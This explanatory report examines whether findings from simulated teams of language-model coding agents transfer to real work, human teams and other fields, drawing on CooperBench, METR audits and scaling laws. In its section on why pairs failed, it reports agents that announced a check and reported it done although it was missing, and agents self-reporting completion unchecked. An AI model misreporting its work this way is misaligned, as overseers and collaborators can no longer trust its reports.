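# Do results from simulated teams of language-model agents transfer to real collaborative work and to fields beyond software?

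## What is a simulated agent team, and what would transfer mean?

A simulated agent team is a small group of AI programs that researchers set to work together on a prepared task, usually programming, under controlled conditions. Each program runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. AI companies also offer tools that let customers run such teams on their own work, and anyone who sets one up has to choose how many programs to use and which, if any, should direct the others. In their experiments, researchers answer these questions for the tasks they chose. The results transfer if they also hold for other work, other settings and other kinds of team.

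### Agents and teams

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an *agent* as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses this feedback to adapt its next actions. A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent through a *harness*, ordinary code that writes the model's instructions, runs the tools the model calls for, passes the results back and starts the next round. For example, an agent repairing a faulty program opens the file, edits a line, runs the program, reads the error message and edits again, without a person stepping in.

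An *agent team* is two or more agents that share a goal and exchange messages or files. Papers often call this a "multi-agent system". *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such teams to networks of computers that split a job. Each agent works from local information, so it learns of a teammate's progress only through a message or a changed file. The agents run at the same time, and any of them can fail.

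As a small example, agents A, B and C might have to build a sign-up form for a website. They need to write the page that visitors see, checks that the email address is valid and the password is long enough, and the server code that stores each entry. All three parts must use the same field names.

In a *centralised team*, one coordinator assigns and combines the work. For example, agent A reads the job, chooses the field names, assigns the page to B and the server code to C, and writes the checks itself. B and C return their files. A joins everything, submits a test entry, finds that the server code rejects the page's date format, and sends C a correction. No agent edits another's file. But if C takes four times as long as B, A must wait for C to finish before it can test the complete work.

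In a *decentralised team*, the members divide the work among themselves. A, B and C all read the job and post proposals. A and B start on the checks at the same moment, and whichever saves last overwrites the other's version without warning. C writes server code that relies on a check that does not exist yet. Then B opens the page that A wrote earlier and replaces the whole file. Mieczkowski and colleagues saw all three kinds of clash in teams that divided their own work. However, if an agent stalls, a teammate can pick up the unfinished part. Dividing the work this way also requires more messages. Three agents form three pairs that may need to talk, compared with two if they all go through a coordinator, which is a small difference. Ten agents form 45 pairs, compared with nine through a coordinator.

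### Why researchers simulate

The code in these experiments is real code, and the agents are of the same general kind that companies use. The simulated part is the workplace. A prepared task description stands in for the client, and a scoring rule stands in for everything that would later show whether the work was any good. A *controlled simulation* in this sense is an experiment in which an agent team does prepared tasks while the researcher fixes or varies the conditions. (Researchers also use the word for experiments in which agents act out human social life, which is a different line of work.)

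Simulated teams are attractive partly because researchers can repeat the same job many times, which would be impractical with a company's staff. Repetition matters because a language model's answers and response time can vary even when the instructions are the same, so a single run is weak evidence. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave three programming jobs, each in three versions, to teams of one to five agents built on three different models. They ran every combination five times, making 675 runs for each way of assigning the work.

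Control over who does which job matters as much. In a firm, managers tend to give large, awkward jobs to teams and small ones to individuals, so comparing teams with individuals mixes up the effect of teamwork with the difficulty of the jobs. In a simulation, the researcher can assign jobs to team designs at random, or give every design the same job, since an agent can start afresh each time. Researchers usually compare teams with the *single-agent baseline*, the result of one agent doing the whole job alone.

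The runs are also cheap. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) reported in *MetaGPT* that small software projects cost $0.92 with a single agent and $1.39 with a team of four.

### The role-playing software companies of 2023

Two systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), helped make programming the usual test bed. Both are now outdated, and their scores provide little evidence about current models, but many later experiments kept their basic set-up.

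ChatDev imitated a software company with a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester, all of them copies of GPT-3.5 with different instructions. The work passed through design, coding and testing. At each step two agents talked, one giving instructions and the other proposing solutions, until they agreed or reached ten rounds. Qian and colleagues assembled 1,200 software requests. A typical one was to develop a game of Gomoku. On average, ChatDev took about 148 seconds per request and produced 144 lines of code.

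MetaGPT gave its agents five roles, from product manager to quality-assurance engineer, and arranged them as an assembly line. The agents exchanged documents in fixed formats instead of chatting, and the engineer agent ran its own code and corrected it up to three times. Hong and colleagues tested the system on 70 software requests of their own and on two existing *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the 164 hand-written programming problems in HumanEval and 87.7% of the 427 short Python tasks in MBPP at the first attempt.

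Programming suited this research because software firms already had written procedures and job titles that a researcher could turn into instructions, and because a computer can run a short program and check the answer within seconds. But Qian and colleagues found it impractical to write tests for whole applications with windows and buttons, so they used indirect measures instead. They also judged their agents better suited to prototypes than to complex real-world applications.

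### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists and social scientists have long had names for the ways a test result can be misleading.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The ability, or "construct", is something like intelligence or teamwork that nobody can measure directly. MetaGPT's score on HumanEval reflects programming skill at least as much as collaboration, because each problem is small enough for one agent to solve alone. ChatDev's "consistency" score was meant to measure whether the software did what the request asked. Qian and colleagues calculated it by turning the request and the code into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measuring how close the lists were. But a program can resemble its request in this sense and still do the wrong thing. Consistency also hardly changed between the end of coding and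 the end of testing, going from 0.796 to 0.802 while the share of programs that ran rose from 77% to 88%.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adopts a remedy that Cronbach and Meehl proposed for psychological tests in 1955. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another more than they agree with tests of other abilities. Two tests of teamwork should therefore rank agent teams in roughly the same order, and that order should differ from the teams' order on a test of solo programming.

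*External validity* is whether a result found in one setting holds in another. Campbell and Stanley framed it in 1963 as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect extends to. *External Validity* (2015) quotes their formulation, then derives formal conditions for such transfer. Mieczkowski and colleagues used only teams of identical agents in their experiments, and a team that mixes strong and weak models may behave differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating any single study as evidence about one configuration, partly because AI systems change fast.

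*Ecological validity* is narrower. It is how closely a study's conditions resemble real life. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave each team a list of twenty subtasks, with the dependencies between them settled in advance and a test file for each, whereas people who build software usually have to discover the dependencies themselves. Gaps like this are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and that only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. However, even a fully realistic study of one company can produce findings that don't hold at another, and an artificial experiment can uncover something that holds nearly everywhere.

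*Predictive validity* is how well a test score predicts a later outcome outside the test. Suppose a firm scores five team designs on a benchmark and then uses all five for six months. If the designs with the best scores produce the code that needs the least repair, the benchmark has predictive validity for that firm, even if the benchmark's tasks don't resemble the firm's work.

### Where a result might transfer

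A test score supports fewer conclusions than people tend to assume. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) writes this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measurement M of a set of models F supports an inference I only together with additional assumptions A. If the inference is about new tasks from the same source as the old ones, the assumptions are modest and mostly statistical: the models have not trained on the test items, the items are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them. Any broader inference needs its own argument, which depends on the target the result is meant to apply to. For agent teams, there are three targets.

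- Other kinds of task: from programming to, say, planning a budget or reviewing a contract.
- Agents in real use: the same sort of work, but with paying customers, old code, interruptions and consequences.
- Human or mixed teams: groups of people, or groups in which people and agents work side by side, as in *ChatCollab* (2024), a system for software teams of both.

A result can transfer to one of these but not another. When Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from ChatDev's instructions, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. Without an instruction to prefer graphical interfaces, the programmer agent wrote programs that worked only by typed commands. This finding could well transfer to agents that draft contracts, because it concerns how instructions affect what a language model writes. It is much less useful to the manager of a human team, because a programmer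 who loses her job title still knows how to build a graphical interface.

The problem of agents overwriting one another's files probably extends to tasks other than coding, since agents that edit a shared budget can destroy one another's work in the same way. But it may disappear in real use if a company's software keeps a separate copy for each agent and merges the copies later.

Some results should transfer to all three targets. For example, if half of a job has to be done in sequence, adding workers can at most halve the time it takes, whether the workers are agents or people.

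### What exactly is supposed to transfer

Claims also differ in strength. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared teams whose tasks the researchers assigned in advance with teams that divided the work themselves. The median team with assigned tasks finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while the median self-organising team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. A reader could take from this the exact numbers, a ranking of the designs, the direction of an effect (assigning tasks in advance speeds teams up) or a mechanism (without assignment, agents overwrite one another's files and spend rounds negotiating).

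Exact numbers are the least likely to transfer. Economists have debated the same problem with laboratory experiments on people, and *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) explains why, using a framework from Falk and Heckman. In this framework, an outcome is Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ), where X₁ is the factor that the experiment varies and the others are everything else that affects Y. For the web form, Y could be the time to completion, X₁ the share of the work that a coordinator assigns in advance, and the rest the model, the tools and the size of the job. The size of an effect carries over if f is separable in X₁, so that the effect of X₁ does not depend on the other factors, and if Y is linear in X₁, so that each further step has the same effect. For the direction to carry over, Y only has to keep rising or keep falling as X₁ grows, and the other factors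 must not reverse the relationship. Agent teams seem unlikely to meet the stricter conditions, because in the same experiments the gain from adding agents depended on which model the team ran on.

Image-recognition models kept nearly the same ranking from one set of pictures to another, even where their accuracy changed a good deal, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to the same essay, this stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Rankings of agent teams have also differed between tests, and two research groups each ranked their own system first. Qian and colleagues, who built ChatDev, found that 88% of its programs ran on the requests they wrote, against 41% of MetaGPT's. Hong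 and colleagues, who built MetaGPT, used their own requests and a four-point scale, and gave MetaGPT 3.75 for working code and ChatDev 2.25.

A mechanism is more useful than a direction because it can be tested and suggests where the result should stop holding. If self-organising teams are slower because their agents overwrite one another's files, then giving each agent a separate copy should remove much of the gap, which anyone can check. But a mechanism can transfer even when the direction reverses. Mieczkowski and colleagues also found that teams with fixed assignments lost more time waiting for their slowest member, a median of 2.64 seconds per round against 1.42 for self-organising teams. Seconds hardly matter in a short coding exercise. But in an office where one agent may wait half a day for access to a database, the self-organising team could finish first even if its agents overwrote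 one another's files just as they did in the experiment.

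## What have controlled experiments on coding teams found?

Experiments on coding teams mainly measure how quickly a team finishes and whether its combined work is correct. Mieczkowski and colleagues focused on speed, with teams of up to five agents. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focused on correctness, testing the combined result after pairs of agents made overlapping changes to the same software. Other researchers have since run newer models on the same or similar tasks, and pairs of agents working at the same time still mostly do worse than one agent alone.

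### How fast a team can be

The three jobs in Mieczkowski's experiments were to write a library of mathematical functions, code that analyses sales data, and code that draws vector images. Each job had twenty subtasks, and each subtask was to write one Python function in its own file. An agent could not claim a function until the team had finished the functions it relied on. In the mathematical library, for example, the variance function uses the mean function, which uses the function that sums a list.

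The researchers made three versions of each job by changing the length of the chain. They then compared the teams' speed with *Amdahl's law*, a formula from 1967 for the gain from adding processors to a computer:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the speedup, the time one worker needs divided by the time the team needs. The share of the work that can be split up is p, and s is the number of workers. The part that can't be split, 1 − p, takes the team as long as it would take one worker, and the rest takes 1/s as long.

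| Version | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | p | Time for five agents (one agent = 1) | Highest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.9/5 = 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84 | 1.2 |

By this formula, each extra agent helps less than the one before. The formula also assumes that the other agents wait while one does the part that can't be split. In these jobs, though, four agents could write independent functions while the fifth worked along the chain. If every function takes equally long, five agents could finish the mixed job in the time of ten functions instead of twenty, a speedup of 2 rather than the formula's 1.7. The highly parallel job could reach a speedup of 5. So the formula ranks the three versions correctly, but their speedups could exceed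 the figures it gives.

When the researchers assigned the work in advance, the teams' speedups followed the predicted order, from the largest on highly parallel jobs to almost none on highly serial ones. On the highly parallel jobs, the typical speedup across team sizes was 2.19, significantly below the formula's limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while teams built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not measurably below the limit.

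### When agents divide the work themselves

Teams that divided the work themselves were slower than the other teams (a median speedup of 0.88 against 1.36) and failed more tests along the way (a median of 19 against 4). In the first round of one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same function, which was supposed to format numbers for the drawing program. Two of them said they would round to two decimal places or left the matter open, and the third said it would round to three.

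Self-organising teams sent more messages, and the number rose with team size. They also had more rounds in which an agent wrote messages but finished nothing. For thirteen rounds in a row, one Claude agent sent the same message saying it was blocked. Agents also wasted messages when they had nothing left to do because a teammate held all the remaining subtasks. In one Gemini run of this kind, 45% of the replies did not advance the work, and several of those congratulated the teammate.

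These messages cost money because AI companies charge by the *token*, a unit of text a few characters long. On the highly serial jobs, teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and were 1.13 times as fast. On jobs that split well, speed rose roughly in proportion to token use. In self-organising teams, token use grew with team size but speed did not.

Self-organising teams lost less time waiting for a slow member than teams with assigned work. For teams with assigned work, the wait was longer when the functions depended on one another. The slowest agent took a median of 3.91 seconds longer than the average on mixed jobs, compared with 1.73 seconds on highly parallel ones.

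### The missing coordinator

Mieczkowski and colleagues describe the teams with assigned work as centralised, but no agent coordinated them. Before each run, a program sorted the functions by their dependencies and assigned them to agents in turn, keeping each chain of dependent functions with a single agent. A real coordinator would need time and tokens to read the job and divide it, and might divide it badly. The experiment therefore compares plans that agents had to work out themselves with a faultless plan that used none of their time or tokens.

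A later experiment, reported in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of what an agent coordinator costs. It used 155 tasks, each made up of two requests for changes to the same software. In *contradictory* tasks, both changes involve the same piece of code and can't simply be added together, but it is possible to write a version that satisfies both requests. In *complementary* tasks, the two changes have to fit together. For example, if one function returns a list, the function that uses it must expect a list.

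A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both requests solved 62% of the contradictory tasks and 86% of the complementary ones. When the researchers told it to pass each request to a separate subagent and write no code itself, its success fell to 58% and 77%, and it used 58% and 18% more tokens. They also tested three models with downloadable weights, each in two harnesses. Delegating lowered average success from 60% to 46% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones, and success fell in all six combinations of model and harness. Average token use also fell, although one combination used 36% more on contradictory tasks. Mediratta and colleagues did not measure speed, so their numbers can't simply be subtracted from the 1.36. But their results make it unlikely that a team led by an agent would match one that is given a perfect plan without having to produce it.

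Two other choices affect Mieczkowski's comparison. Agents reported their own subtasks as complete, and nobody independently checked that the functions passed their tests, so some runs may have been fast partly because some of the work was wrong. When a run exceeded the limit on rounds, the researchers discarded it and retried up to twice. All 91 of these repeats involved self-organising teams, 60 of them built on GPT-5.2. Leaving out the slowest runs makes self-organising teams look faster than they were, so this bias runs in the opposite direction to the one from the free plan. Self-organising teams were probably even slower than the median of 0.88 suggests, and teams with a real coordinator would probably have been slower than 1.36.

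### CooperBench: two agents, two features

Khatua and colleagues started with 34 changes that programmers had made to twelve open-source libraries. They grouped each change with other features they wrote that somebody might plausibly want at the same time, for a total of 199 features. Pairing the features within each group produced 652 tasks. The features were small, averaging 52 changed lines in one or two files. To make sure the features in each group were compatible, the researchers also wrote one solution that contained all of them and passed all the tests.

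One task concerned Jinja, a library for generating web pages and other text. Jinja has a function that sorts items into groups, for example users by city. One agent had to add an option that decides whether "CA" and "ca" belong in the same group. The other had to add an option that lists the groups in reverse order. Both options belong in the line of code that lists the function's inputs. In 77% of all tasks, the researchers' own solutions to the two features clashed in a similar way.

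Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the code. It could message its partner at any time but could not see the partner's edits. When both had finished or used up their 100 actions, the researchers combined the two versions with git, the standard program for tracking and merging changes to code. A small language model cleaned up trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeded only if the combined code passed the tests for both features. For the single-agent baseline, one agent received both features.

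The difference between the two conditions is the *coordination gap*, the drop in success when two agents share work that one could do alone. The percentages below come from the numbers of solved tasks that Khatua and colleagues report.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
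| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |
| All five | 32% | 17% | 46% |

The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have attention to spare for coordination when the programming is easy, and less as it gets harder. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though, because on the hardest tasks a pair can't do much worse than a single agent that almost never succeeds.

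In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brought its own feature, as in the main experiment, some decline would occur even if the agents worked together smoothly, because more features would have to pass. If features passed independently and at the same rate, 68.6% success with two would predict about 57% with three and 47% with four. The observed drop is steeper, so the extra agents probably did interfere with one another's work, but the size of that effect is hard to tell without a score for one agent building the same three or four features.

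### Is the loss 30% or 50%?

Khatua and colleagues report in their summary that agents have 30% lower success on average when they work together. In their introduction, they report that pairs built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 25% success, around 50% below a single agent.

The 50% figure refers to the leading models and is rounded up from losses of 42% and 45%. The 30% figure is meant to be an average over all five models, including weak ones that had few successes to lose, but it doesn't match the paper's own results. Together the five models lost 46% by a simple count of solved tasks, and 41% by a measure that gives easy and hard tasks equal weight. For that measure, Khatua and colleagues sorted the tasks into ten bands of difficulty, drew a curve of success across the bands for each condition and compared the areas under the curves.

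Later accounts of the study differ in the same way. The abstract of a workshop version of *CooperBench* still gives an average drop of 30%. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the senior researcher, Diyi Yang, says that the best agents lose "nearly half their capability" in pairs. Khatua and colleagues changed the wording to "at least 30%" in the October 2026 conference version. The best summary for the models of late 2025 is a loss of somewhat more than 40%.

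### Why the pairs failed

Letting the agents talk made almost no difference to the final result. GPT-5 pairs solved 28% of the tasks whether or not they could send messages. A plain git merge worked in 20% of the tasks with messages and 14% without, but the automatic clean-up resolved many of the remaining conflicts, which removed the advantage. Some models used as much as a fifth of their actions on messages.

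The agents on the Jinja task exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. They never settled whether the function should ignore capitalization by default, and their versions were inconsistent. Khatua and colleagues conclude from such cases that agents are good at agreeing where to edit but poor at agreeing what the code should do. The researchers may have encouraged this by telling the agents to coordinate by giving exact files and line numbers and to divide each file into separate sections. They gave no comparable instruction to agree on default values or on how the two features should behave together.

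To find the underlying causes, the researchers read the records of 50 failed runs.

- In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan and still worked as if the partner's code would not exist. For example, one agent was told exactly where a list of filters would go, and the combined code failed anyway.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One announced a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the check was missing from the combined code.
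- In 26%, communication itself broke down, as when an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

These percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 runs, too few to be sure which cause is most common. In the conference version, Khatua and colleagues combine broken promises and wrong expectations into one cause and add that agents have trouble using version-control tools such as git.

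### The comparison with human teams

In January 2026, Khatua and colleagues contrasted their agents with human teams, "where adding teammates typically improves rather than diminishes productivity". They assumed that this would hold for their tasks, which no people had attempted. It is not obvious that two programmers who are not allowed to see each other's code would do better than one working alone.

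Khatua and colleagues have since tested human developers under the same restrictions. In the conference version of their paper, pairs of developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks, while agents solved 3 out of 10. Measuring how much developers lose by splitting the work would also require a score for one developer building both features, but the loss on these tasks can't exceed one in ten because the pairs solved nine. Khatua and colleagues take this as evidence that splitting the work doesn't by itself make the agents fail. They also found that pairs of the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature when working alone.

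### Has the gap shrunk?

At least one newer model still does much worse in pairs than alone on CooperBench. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents and pairs built on Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the benchmark's tasks. A single agent solved 26 and an ordinary pair solved 13. This 50% drop is about as large as the drop for the models of late 2025.

Du and colleagues then ran the same model in Relic, their own system, in which agents propose rules after repeated problems and software enforces those the team adopts. A Relic pair solved 28 of the 47 tasks. That was two more than a single agent solved, which could easily be luck, but fifteen more than the ordinary pair, which is a large difference for the same model. Much of the coordination gap may therefore depend on how a team is organised.

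Du and colleagues also judged 183 of the 652 tasks to be broken. Relic solved 79.1% of the other 469, compared with 74.4% for the best previously published team with a leader and 59.1% for the best previously published pair of equals. Du and colleagues both built Relic and decided which tasks to leave out, although they left out the same ones for every system. If they are right about the broken tasks, the original success rates were too low for both single agents and pairs.

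*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared several team designs in 200 paired runs and concluded that a difference of up to about 15 percentage points could be noise. Some results in *TeamBench* (2026), which compares a single agent with a team of agents in fixed roles, fall within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.0 points from working as a team, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 16.7. Claude Opus 4.7, which did better alone than either of them, gained 2.2, and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4. Models that struggle alone seem to benefit most from a team, but the last two differences are too small to show whether a team helps or hurts stronger models.

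The losses Mediratta and colleagues measured are too large to be this kind of noise. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of their tasks and the six combinations of open models and harnesses on all 155. As in CooperBench, either one agent received both requests, or two agents received one each and worked at the same time. In the simplest two-agent version, neither agent had any indication that the other existed.

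| Set-up | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two agents, with messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Two agents, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |

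Single agents and pairs also failed in different ways. In 92% of its solo failures, Opus 4.8 had written code that did something other than what the tests required. When two agents failed on a contradictory task, 58% of the failures were cases where each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two worked.

These tasks are harder for pairs than those in CooperBench because Mediratta and colleagues kept only contradictory tasks, in which two correct solutions can't simply be merged. Together, the two benchmarks' results don't show that newer models alone have closed the gap. A Relic pair matched a single agent on ordinary overlapping features, but it had software to enforce the team's rules. The gap remains wide when two requests require conflicting changes to the same code and the agents work at the same time, each having seen only one request.

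### How much of the gap is missing information?

In both experiments, the single agent sees both requests, while each member of a pair sees only its own. This difference in information could explain part of the coordination gap.

Mediratta and colleagues tested this by giving each agent its partner's request word for word and telling them to solve both problems jointly. On contradictory tasks, Opus 4.8 pairs scored 56%, up from 20% with ordinary messages and close to the 62% of a single agent. The pairs with ordinary messages could have obtained the same information by sending each other their requests at the start, but they mostly failed to use messaging well. The agents usually wrote about the right topics, but they read messages late or never, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Even when they agreed on a correct design, a run could fail because each left the merging to the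 other, or because they chose different variable names.

A stronger model won't help an agent that never receives the information it needs. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), agents had to adapt their code to a change elsewhere in the project. Without any signal about the change, a leading model, a small model and a model from a second company all scored 0. With a plan that described the change, the leading models adapted every time and the small one 60% of the time. So better models can be expected to make better use of what a teammate tells them.

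*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested whether the gap arises because partial information is hard to piece together, even for a single agent. When one agent received both of the incomplete views that a pair would normally hold separately, it kept 93% to 99% of the score it reached with the complete problem. Pairs with the same two views did much worse with all eleven models tested, and 80% to 86% of the total loss arose only once the views were split between two agents. Changing only the instructions recovered a substantial part of that loss. Khatua and colleagues had gained little from rewording their instructions, so the benefit of better instructions seems to depend on the task.

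The simplest remedy in Mediratta's experiment was to have the agents take turns. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, Opus 4.8's success rate on contradictory tasks rose from 16% to 54%, with almost the same number of tokens as working simultaneously. Giving each agent a second turn used many more tokens and brought no clear improvement. But when agents took turns on contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-overs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits doubled the overwriting rate across all tasks from 15% to 30%, because agents often mistook the other agent's changes for failed attempts at their own request.

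Taking turns also eliminates the speedup that Mieczkowski and colleagues were measuring. If each agent must wait for the previous one to finish, p in Amdahl's law is zero, and a team of any size is no faster than one agent.

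## How do the simulated tasks differ from real work?

Before agents start on a benchmark task, somebody has usually written down what they must build, collected the files they need and prepared a way of scoring the result. In a company, much of that preparation is part of the job. Leaving it out can make all agents look better or worse than they would be at work, or favour one way of organising them over another. The second problem is more serious for a firm choosing between a team and a single agent, because if both scores are too high, they may still show which option is better.

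### Hidden dependencies

Misjudging which parts of a job depend on others can have serious consequences. Mieczkowski and colleagues listed the dependencies in advance, so their agents did not face this risk.

Suppose a shop asks five agents to move its website to a new payment company. The work has twenty equal pieces, and only two must be done in sequence, so 90% of it can be split up. By Amdahl's law, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one. If one agent would take 100 hours, the team should take at least 28.

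Then the agents discover that the refunds need the new payment records, the invoices need the refunds, the monthly accounts need the invoices, and so on. Ten of the twenty pieces now form a chain, so only half the work can be split up. The limit falls to 1.7, and the job takes 60 hours instead of 28, even if every agent works as well as expected. It would probably take even longer, because the formula leaves out rework, such as rebuilding invoices that an agent built before the team discovered the chain.

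Experiments that list the dependencies in advance tend to overstate how much time a team saves. They also favour fixed assignments, since a plan works best when nothing unexpected turns up. Teams that divide the work themselves can reassign it when a new dependency appears, but they had little chance to do so in Mieczkowski's experiments.

### When another agent slows the team down

A manager who sees the 28 hours being lost might add more agents. By Amdahl's law this would help a little, with ten agents raising the limit from 1.7 to 1.8. But the formula leaves out the time and effort that coordination takes, so under it an extra agent never does harm. Frederick Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, that adding people to a late project makes it later.

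Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analyses a formula for computer systems that allows for this, the *Universal Scalability Law*:

S(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

S is again the speedup and N is the number of workers. The constant a reflects the time workers lose waiting for something that only one of them can use at a time. The constant b reflects the time each pair of workers spends keeping their copies of the work consistent. If b is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and a is the share of the work that can't be split up.

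The effect is easier to see in the time a team needs, as a share of the time one agent needs:

1/S(N) = 1/N + a(N − 1)/N + b(N − 1)

The first term is the work divided among the agents, and each new agent reduces it by less than the one before. The last term grows by b with every new agent, so eventually each new agent adds more than it saves. The table uses illustrative values, a = 0.1 and b = 0.02, not measurements of any real team.

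| Agents | Speedup without coordination costs (b = 0) | Speedup with b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 45 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

Speed peaks at √((1 − a)/b) agents, which is 6.7 here, so a team of seven is fastest. A team of 45 is no faster than one agent. If hidden dependencies raise a to 0.5, as in the shop example, the fastest team has five agents and is only 1.5 times as fast as a single agent.

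Mieczkowski and colleagues leave testing this law on agent teams to future work. Their teams had at most five agents, so an experiment of that size might show only the rising part of the curve. A firm that relied on that trend to build a team of twenty agents could get worse results than with a smaller team.

Accuracy can similarly rise and then fall as a team grows. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a team built on the model Qwen2.5-72B solved 61% of algebra questions with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. These percentages are consistent with a test of 51 questions, and if so, the fall from four agents to eight amounts to four questions. But accuracy also rose and then fell when agents built on another model debated in a group. The researchers attribute the decline to coordination overhead because it persisted when they held text length fixed.

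Coordination overhead also depends on who has to communicate with whom. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that a fixed communication structure can keep this overhead down as the number of agents grows. A value of b estimated for one team design may therefore be wrong for another.

### Requirements that change or were never complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI-evaluation organisation METR, tested agents on three collections of tasks, mostly in software, in which little changes unless the agent changes it. In real work, clients change their minds and colleagues edit the same files.

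Fixed requirements probably make teams look more effective than they would be if requirements changed. A team has to pass a change on to every member whose work it affects, while a single agent only has to be told once. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, agents that received no signal about a change never adapted to it.

Incomplete requirements can instead make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark made from past changes to software projects. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In some of them, the hidden tests enforce requirements that the task description omits and that nobody could reasonably infer. The programmers who made the original changes often discussed them at length with the project's maintainers. An agent that can't ask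 anyone about the missing requirements may fail even when its code is sensible.

Making a task vaguer doesn't always hurt agents, though. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a folder of research papers, replaced the file names with meaningless ones and gave less information about where to look. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's model o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", but the document was called the "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. With vaguer instructions it searched more widely. A change that makes a task harder for people may therefore not make it harder for agents.

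### Passing the tests and satisfying people

Most coding experiments use a program to check whether the work is good enough, but in a real project a person reads the code before it becomes part of the product. METR has compared the two standards twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes how an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of its submissions and found none ready to use. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix these four. The original programmers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task, so the agent's work was still useful, but much less so than its passing the tests would suggest.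 Both projects have unusually high standards, and METR expects that agents might do better where people care less about documentation and formatting.

The later study was larger and used more realistic judges. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. These were solutions to tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and nearly all had passed its tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years ago. They did not know which changes were written by AI.

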